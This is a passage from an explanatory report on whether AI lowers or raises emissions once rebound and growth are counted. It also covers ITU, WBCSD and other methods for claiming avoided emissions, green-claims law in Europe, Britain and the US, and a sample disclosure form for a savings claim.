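- Applications of AI lower emissions everywhere by up to 10 per cent. The researchers chose values that give a cut of 3 Gt in 2035, between the estimates of the IEA and of Stern and colleagues.
- AI speeds up innovation and automates work, so the economy produces more and uses more machines.

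The model also assumes that AI reduces the damage from warming, for instance through better flood forecasts.

The researchers compared two futures with AI to one without it. In the modest AI future, AI resembles earlier digital technology, and output per person grows by 2.1 per cent a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 per cent in 2100, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. Climate policy stays weak in all three cases, with a carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to about $43 in 2100.

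| In 2100 | No AI | Modest growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions without AI (Gt CO2) | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by economic growth | | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Avoided by AI applications | | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming (°C) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Subtracting the published figures gives avoided emissions of 8.3 and 12.3 Gt, which is 10 per cent of the emissions in each case. The savings have therefore reached the limit set by the researchers, who took it from a wide range of studies because no direct estimate exists. They tested limits from 0 to 20 per cent, and at 20 per cent, emissions in the modest future would be about 68 Gt, still more than without AI. The researchers calculate that AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28 per cent in the modest future, and about 90 per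 cent in the other, to offset the emissions it adds.

The computing figures are probably too high because the 220 Mt, like the IEA's figure, covers all data centres. If AI caused 15 per cent of those emissions, the computing row in the modest future would fall to about 1.5 Gt. Total emissions would then be about 68 Gt, and the growth row alone would still support the conclusion.

Growth is the more important and more uncertain assumption. In the modest future, AI raises output per person by about 14 per cent by 2100, but the growth row adds 21 per cent to emissions. The model links emissions to the amount of machinery and buildings, which automation increases. If AI mostly improved software and services, the economy would probably need less new machinery.

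The result also depends on weak climate policy. With the carbon tax that maximises welfare, warming this century would reach 2.6°C without AI, 2.8°C in the modest future and 3.3°C in the other. If governments hold warming to 2°C, the extra growth from AI can't add to it but forces them to cut emissions sooner. In the researchers' sensitivity tests, the assumed harm from warming affected the results most, because greater harm slows the economy and so lowers emissions.

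### Savings in offices, increases in factories and transport

In July 2026, he and colleagues used a different approach to estimate how AI would change energy use in American commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport. They started from ratings of how many tasks in each occupation an AI model could speed up. They then assigned each occupation to one of the three sectors and multiplied each sector's energy use by the average rating of its workers. The result, 3,550 TWh of energy "exposed" to AI, includes gas and fuel as well as electricity.

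They then calculated the change in energy use:

change = exposed energy × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + extra activity) − 1]

For each input, they took a range from published studies, then drew 10,000 random combinations of values. The efficiency and activity columns below show the averages that their ranges imply, and the last two columns show their results.

| Sector | Exposed energy (TWh) | Less energy per unit of activity | Extra activity | Change in energy use (TWh) | Range of 90% of draws |
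|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 1,230 | 15% | 12% | −64 | −147 to +23 |
| Industry | 1,320 | 17% | 55% | +366 | +144 to +642 |
| Transport | 1,000 | 21% | 69% | +328 | +117 to +592 |
| Total | 3,550 | | | +633 | +152 to +1,207 |

The total assumes full adoption and is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023. At a quarter of full adoption, it would be about 158 TWh. States with a lot of industry and freight would see the largest increases, led by Texas with 126 TWh, while New York would add about 12 TWh.

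Commercial buildings show a net energy saving because demand for them hardly responds to lower costs. He and colleagues assume that factories and hauliers respond strongly, and this assumption largely determines whether energy use rises or falls in each sector. They scale each sector's activity response by a multiplier, and energy use rises once the multiplier passes about 0.8. They chose a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for the other two sectors. They describe their percentages of draws as a test of robustness within these ranges, not as probabilities.

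In the usual definition, the averages in the table amount to a rebound of about 66 per cent for commercial buildings and about 265 per cent for industry and transport. The second figure is far above the 55 per cent for manufacturing and 32 per cent for road transport that the same researchers cite. Applying those two rates directly would turn the increases in industry and transport into savings, and all three sectors together would save about 300 TWh. He and colleagues tried a stricter conversion of the published rates, which halved the total increase, to 316 TWh. Energy use still rose in industry and transport and fell in commercial buildings.

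There is a good argument for a high rebound in these two sectors, because published rates mostly describe technologies that save only energy, whereas AI may also save wages. If hauliers no longer had to pay drivers, freight prices could fall much further than they would from fuel savings alone, and demand could rise accordingly. The estimate is therefore most plausible for AI that replaces workers, and has little bearing on a controller that only trims a factory's fuel use.

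The researchers left out entirely new activities that AI might make possible, which would add to energy use. They also treated a sector's energy use as proportional to its exposed employment, although speeding up a factory's paperwork does not change how much gas its furnace burns. Giving more weight to workers who run machinery than to office staff produces almost the same total, about 650 TWh.

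### Why large net savings and net increases can both appear

DICE-AI includes the consequences of growth, which the IEA scenario leaves out, so it projects more emissions in 2100 even though it starts from savings about twice as large in 2035. Both could be right if AI lowers emissions in the 2030s and raises them later. The estimates also cover different technologies. The IEA mostly studies AI that adjusts machines, vehicles and buildings, while He and colleagues study AI that takes over or speeds up people's tasks.

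The IEA's 1,400 Mt saving is about 4 per cent of energy-related emissions. Brockway and colleagues cite comparisons between countries in which energy use per person rises by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income. If emissions follow energy use, an extra 4.5 to 6 per cent of economic output would cancel the whole saving. In DICE-AI's modest scenario, AI adds about 4 per cent to output by the middle of the century, which would cancel most of it.

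Whether to count that growth depends on the claim. A company that says its software saves energy in a building does not need to account for AI's effect on the world economy. Someone who says that AI as a whole lowers emissions needs to include that effect, because faster growth is one of the main benefits that supporters of AI expect.

### When rebound leaves people better off

A tenant who turns up the heating because it has become cheaper saves less energy. But they get a warmer room, which they value more than the money they would have saved. A high rebound therefore doesn't show that an efficiency gain was useless, although it weakens a claim to have cut emissions.

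DICE-AI compares the gains from AI with the harm from extra warming. In the modest future, AI is worth as much to people as a permanent 7.6 per cent rise in consumption, and the added warming reduces that by 1.6 points, or about a fifth. In the industrial-revolution future, warming offsets about a quarter of the gain. These results depend on how much harm warming is assumed to do. With one of the two alternative damage estimates that the researchers tried, the harm in the modest future slightly exceeded the gains. The model also treats the world as a single household, so it can't show whether the people who gain from AI are the ones who lose from floods and droughts.

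Climate policy can preserve most of the benefit. With the best carbon tax in the model, climate costs offset less than 4 per cent of the gains in either future. In the Austrian model, a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuels cancelled the rebound. Freitag and colleagues argue that a global limit on emissions would let digital technology raise living standards without raising emissions.

### Reporting a saving that allows for rebound

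A seller can start by publishing total consumption next to consumption per unit. The factory in the earlier example would report that energy per tonne fell by 10 per cent, output rose by 8 per cent and total energy use fell by 2.8 per cent. The gap between the two measures can be much larger. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures showing that data centres handled 4.4 times as much work in 2022 as in 2015 and used 20 to 70 per cent more energy, even though energy per unit of work fell by more than 60 per cent.

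Measuring rebound requires an estimate of what output would have been without the AI system. The factory might have sold 8 per cent more anyway because a competitor closed, in which case the growth isn't rebound. One way to check is to compare its sales with those of similar factories. In an office, the equivalents of output are floor area, opening hours and room temperature. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether energy use stayed high because the software failed or because the tenants chose warmer rooms.

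A range is more honest than a single deduction for effects that the seller can't measure. The office that avoided 6.2 tonnes at the meter could report that about 4.3 tonnes would remain at an economy-wide rebound of 30 per cent, 3.1 at 50 per cent and none at 100 per cent. These rates are only a rough guide to one product because they describe whole economies, and they include some direct rebound that the meter has already captured. The seller should state both limitations and report the measured 6.2 tonnes separately.

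## Publishing a claim that others can check

A company that wants outsiders to trust its savings figure can use a method published by one of several organisations instead of inventing its own. All the methods are voluntary, and they differ in ways that change the result.

### The ITU's method

The most detailed guidance is L.1480, an ITU recommendation for assessing how digital products change emissions in other sectors. The edition in force, ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), replaced one from December 2022. According to AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), the new edition adds a formula for the calculation and two worked examples. AIOTI, a European industry alliance for connected devices, helped write the formula with Orange, Huawei and the research institute Fraunhofer IIS, so companies that sell digital products have helped write the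 rules for measuring those products' benefits.

An assessment has six steps:

1. Set the goal and the depth of the assessment.
2. Define the scope. The assessor describes the product and the situation without it, and draws a "consequence tree", a diagram that branches from the product into every change it causes.
3. Collect data and calculate. The assessor separates uses that replace something, such as a video call instead of a trip, from extra uses that replace nothing.
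4. Interpret the result by testing the data, the assumptions and the uncertainty.
5. Report it.
6. Have it critically reviewed.

How assessors treat rebound and other higher-order effects depends on the depth of the assessment. At Tier 1 they must quantify these effects if they can do so robustly, and otherwise describe them in words. At Tier 2 they only have to identify them. At Tier 3 they "should" identify them, and the ITU does not consider the result rigorous. Orange adds that companies may use only Tier 1 results in external communication, and only after a third party has reviewed them. The Stockholm schools study, which followed L.1480, had no third-party review.

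Even a Tier 1 figure may leave rebound unsubtracted, because a description in words satisfies the rule. A reader should look for the number.

Orange's own study of remote working shows how much higher-order effects can matter. Canet (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the use of ICT solutions on GHG emissions*, compared 2020 and 2022 at an Orange site in Rennes. The share of staff working remotely rose from 35 to 80 per cent, and the time they worked remotely rose from 1.5 to two days a week.

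| Effect | Change in emissions (tCO2e) |
|---|---|
| Less travel | −182.9 |
| Video calls | +2.1 |
| Remaining commutes and new daily trips | +55.9 |
| Heating at home | +13.9 |
| Total | −111.0 |

Dividing the travel saving by the emissions from the video calls alone gives a ratio of 87, but including all the added emissions lowers it to 2.5. The 111 tonnes measure the effect of working from home, and the software accounts for only part of it, as with Swisscom's savings during the pandemic.

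### Who may claim a saving

The GHG Protocol requires companies to report avoided emissions separately from their own Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. A company that emits 1 Mt and helps its customers avoid 5 Mt has still emitted 1 Mt. If it could subtract its customers' savings, it could report falling emissions while its own emissions rose every year. Benedini and colleagues apply the same principle to IT companies, saying they may not use avoided emissions to call themselves or their products carbon-neutral. L.1480 still allows a seller to subtract a product's footprint from the emissions the product saves, because this doesn't change the company's own emissions report.

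The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, restricts who may make a claim at all. Its guidance, first issued in 2023, sets three conditions:

- The company has a credible climate strategy with targets based on climate science.
- Climate science recognises that the product can lower emissions, and customers do not use it to produce or sell fossil fuels.
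- The product makes a direct and significant contribution to the saving.

An AI agent that interprets seismic data for an oil company would fail the second condition. Google's solar mapping tool might fail the third, depending on how one reads "significant". The updated *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025) adds advice on sharing savings, tracing data, reporting and verification. It compares emissions with a "most likely" alternative, so a seller can't choose an unusually dirty one, though people will still disagree about what is most likely.

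The Net Zero Initiative guide for IT, by Benedini and colleagues, sets six conditions and is the strictest on digital products. A seller must explain how its product changes a physical system, and why the customer could not have cut the same emissions without IT. It must count electricity at the local grid's emission rate, even if it buys renewable power. It may not apply one customer's saving to its whole customer base.

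Under one of the guide's rules, a seller can't claim avoided emissions just because its AI software replaces a human job. An example in AIOTI's report conflicts with this rule. In a planned factory system, cameras, AI software and a robotic arm replace people who look for faulty products. AIOTI counts emissions from the inspectors' commuting, their waste and the energy their bodies use at work. But an inspector who loses the job still needs food, and probably commutes to another job. The seller could properly claim a saving from scrapping fewer products. AIOTI calls the assessment Tier 3 and does not intend its results for public comparisons at this stage, but a sales department could easily quote such a number without that caveat.

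### Dividing a saving among several firms

Under L.1480, firms should preferably describe their contributions instead of giving them numerical shares. This avoids false precision, but it leaves an investor who owns shares in three of the firms without a total. ISS (2026), which advises investors, gives the example of a solar project that avoids 100 tonnes of emissions. If the electricity company, the panel maker and the inverter maker each report 100 tonnes, a fund that holds all three appears to have avoided 300 tonnes.

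Two years before L.1480 appeared, Bergmark, Coroamă and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Assessing the Environmental Effects Induced by ICT Services*, proposed a way to split savings. Pernilla Bergmark, of the network supplier Ericsson, later helped lead the ITU group responsible for the standard. The proposal sorts contributors into three levels:

- A is the complete service, such as AI heating control.
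- B is equipment or software made specially for it, such as its sensors.
- C is general equipment, such as phone networks and cloud servers.

The claims within level A must add up to 100 per cent of the saving, as must those within level B. On each of these levels, the item's inventor, developer, owner and operator get 25 per cent each, and a firm with several roles adds up its shares.

Suppose heating control avoids 1,000 tonnes. The software company may claim 750 tonnes because it invented, developed and operates the service, and the landlord who bought the service may claim 250. If the service needs two special devices, each accounts for 500 tonnes on level B, and a sensor maker that invented and developed one of them may claim 250. The cloud company, on level C, may say only that it contributed to a service that avoided 1,000 tonnes. Nobody may add the levels together, because all three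 cover the same 1,000 tonnes.

Bergmark and colleagues admit that the equal shares are a pragmatic choice. The rule prevents double counting within a level, but the 25 per cent does not show what each firm changed. They also divide overlapping savings between services in proportion to what each would save alone. The 1,676 kg saved by the commuter in the earlier example would be divided into 559 kg for home working, 140 kg for better routes and 978 kg for the electric car.

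ISS prefers to allocate savings among companies by revenue, because financial data are easier to find than comparable physical data. In its comparison of solar electricity companies, crediting each company with the full saving produced figures about three to six times higher than allocating by revenue. Bergmark and colleagues object that money is a poor measure of importance, since a decisive idea may have cost nothing, and that firms often keep their costs secret.

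Guidance differs on how to divide a saving among the firms that contributed to it. According to ISS, the GHG Protocol accepts percentages agreed by the firms, and the WBCSD accepts financial measures when nobody can determine the exact contribution. The choice of method matters most to someone adding up the claims of many firms. A customer deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the whole saving, so a seller should publish that first, name the other contributors and give its own share separately.

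### What "net" leaves out

GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' association GSMA, has followed the 2019 enablement study with *Enablement effect 2.0* (2026), which it describes as aligned with L.1480. The new study covers manufacturing, transport, energy, buildings and agriculture, and GSMA Intelligence says it gives the "net" effect of digital technology.

Under L.1480, the net second-order effect is the saving minus only the emissions of the digital product itself (Bergmark, 2023, *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480*). Rebound is a higher-order effect, so a study can follow this definition and publish a "net" saving that still includes the tonnes that rebound cancels. GSMA Intelligence's public summary mentions neither the tier of the assessment nor an outside reviewer, and readers need an account to download the full report.

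The study also calculates how much each region must cut emissions by 2030 to stay on course for net zero in 2050. Those required cuts are useful for planning, but they can't serve as a baseline for measuring avoided emissions. If a region needs to cut 100 Mt and digital technology could contribute 20 Mt, that 20 Mt has not yet been avoided.

The World Economic Forum's *From Paradox to Progress* (2025) explains that the Forum's "net-positive AI energy" covers energy and other resources, as well as grid reliability, energy security and lower operating costs.

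| | GSMA Intelligence | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Digital technology in five sectors | AI |
| What it compares | Emissions | Energy and resources, with wider benefits |
| What "net" deducts | The technology's own emissions, if used as in L.1480 | Energy and resources over AI's life cycle |
| What remains open | Tier, reviewer, treatment of rebound | Baseline, period, attribution, common unit |

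The Forum's definition has no rule for combining its parts. An AI system might save 1,000 MWh of electricity but use an extra 5,000 cubic metres of cooling water, and the definition does not settle whether that is net-positive. It also leaves open whether each product must pass the test or only AI as a whole. If only the total counts, savings from efficient heating controllers could offset the impact of video generation.

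The Forum collected more than 130 examples from over 15 countries. It reports that 81 per cent include some transparent measurement, often a dashboard or carbon tracker, but few use standardised reporting or outside validation. Its one example of third-party verification, a French software product called CartoBio, describes removing features and redesigning the interface but doesn't mention a verifier. Its summary cites heating and cooling savings of 15.8 and 42 per cent from two case studies by the vendor BrainBox AI. The Forum rightly recommends independent audits, but its examples aren't yet enough to show that any of these systems is net-positive.

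A newer ITU recommendation, L.1520, could add to the confusion. ITU's *Enablement indicator of information and communication technologies to other sectors* (2026) sets out indicators of the benefits of digital technology. According to CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* (2026), these include costs, operational performance and reliability as well as emissions, and the document is guidance rather than a compliance tool. A company that cites "the ITU standard" should therefore give its number and, for L.1480, the tier.

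### What the law requires

Companies can ignore these methods, but they can't lawfully mislead their customers. The main new rule in Europe is Directive 2024/825 on empowering consumers for the green transition, which requires EU countries to apply its provisions from 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to the EU's list of banned ones:

- calling a product "green" or "climate-friendly" in general terms without recognised excellent environmental performance
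- making a claim about a whole product or business that is true only of one part
- claiming that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate because the seller offsets its emissions

The directive also treats a claim about future environmental performance as potentially misleading unless the company has a detailed, public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. A company would need such a plan to say "Our thermostats will save a million tonnes by 2030", but not to report last year's measured savings, which it must still be able to prove.

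These rules cover sales to consumers, so they apply to Google Maps' fuel-saving routes and smart thermostats. A heating controller sold to a property company falls under older, less specific EU rules on misleading advertising. Policy papers, such as Google's climate advice to the EU, make the largest claims and probably fall outside both sets of rules.

The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to support explicit environmental claims with evidence and have an accredited verifier approve them before publication. In June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations stopped. Companies therefore have no duty under it to get a savings claim approved in advance.

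In its Green Claims Code, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asks companies to make claims that are truthful, clear and backed by evidence, to compare like with like, and to consider a product's whole life cycle. Since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court. The advertising industry's code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, also requires environmental claims to cover the full life cycle unless the advertisement states otherwise. An advertisement that gave the ratio for the computing alone would have to state that limit.

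American federal law bans deceptive marketing. The Federal Trade Commission explains how it applies this ban to environmental claims in its Green Guides, last revised in 2012, which also cover sales between businesses. In one example, a rug maker raises the recycled content of its rugs from 2 to 3 per cent and advertises "50% more recycled content". The claim is arithmetically true, but it probably gives buyers the false impression of a large change. Advertising a 600-fold saving without mentioning that it amounts to two tonnes carries a similar risk.

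Courts also examine the basis for environmental claims. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court barred Apple from advertising a watch as a "CO2-neutral product". Apple relied on a tree-planting project in Paraguay, but the leases on most of the project's land were secured only until 2029. The case concerned hardware and offsets, but a seller that counts 25 years of avoided emissions from a product its customers could stop using next year would have similar difficulty proving its claim.

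### A disclosure form

A seller can fit everything a reader needs to check a claim on one page. The ten-field form below is filled in for an invented claim: "In 2025 our AI heating controller cut gas use in 80 offices by 6 per cent and avoided 480 tCO2e."

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Measured or modelled | Gas use measured by the gas company's meters. Emissions and footprint calculated. |
| 2. Baseline | 40,000 MWh. We drew lots among 160 volunteer offices. Half got the controller, and half waited a year. The baseline is the treated offices' gas use in 2024, adjusted by the change in the waiting offices. Actual use was 37,600 MWh. |
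| 3. Boundary | Whole buildings for a full year. The footprint covers servers, model training and control boxes. It leaves out the offices' existing sensors. |
| 4. Emission factor | 0.2 tCO2e per MWh of gas burned. Local grid average of 0.3 tCO2e per MWh for the servers' electricity. |
| 5. AI footprint | 20 tCO2e a year: 3 for electricity, 1 for making the servers, 16 for making the control boxes. |
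| 6. Attribution | We claim the whole saving. The offices' sensors, made by another firm, were also necessary. Do not add our figure to that firm's. |
| 7. Rebound | The meters include the effect of warmer rooms. Owners kept about €120,000 after paying for licences. Spending it could add about 36 tCO2e, which we have not subtracted. |
| 8. Uncertainty | 95 per cent confidence interval for the saving: 2.9 to 9.1 per cent, or about 230 to 730 tCO2e. |
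| 9. Who verified it | A consultancy that we paid recalculated the saving from the meter data. Nobody outside the company has checked the footprint. |
| 10. Raw data | Monthly readings for all 160 offices, without names, the results of the draw and our spreadsheet are on our website. |

A reader can check the main figure in a minute. Subtracting 37,600 MWh from 40,000 MWh leaves 2,400 MWh, which at 0.2 tonnes per MWh is 480 tonnes. Dividing 480 by 20 gives a ratio of 24, and subtracting 20 from 480 gives a net saving of 460 tonnes. Given the uncertainty in field 8, the ratio could plausibly be from about 12 to 36, so "24 times" would overstate the trial's precision.

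The form also shows the claim's limits. The offices volunteered, so the 6 per cent saving may not apply to other offices. The unchecked footprint matters less, because the low end of the savings range would exceed it even if it were five times larger. But the seller could not present the claim as a fully reviewed L.1480 assessment. A fair advertisement would read: "In a randomised trial of 160 offices, our controller cut gas use by about 6 per cent (range 3 to 9)."
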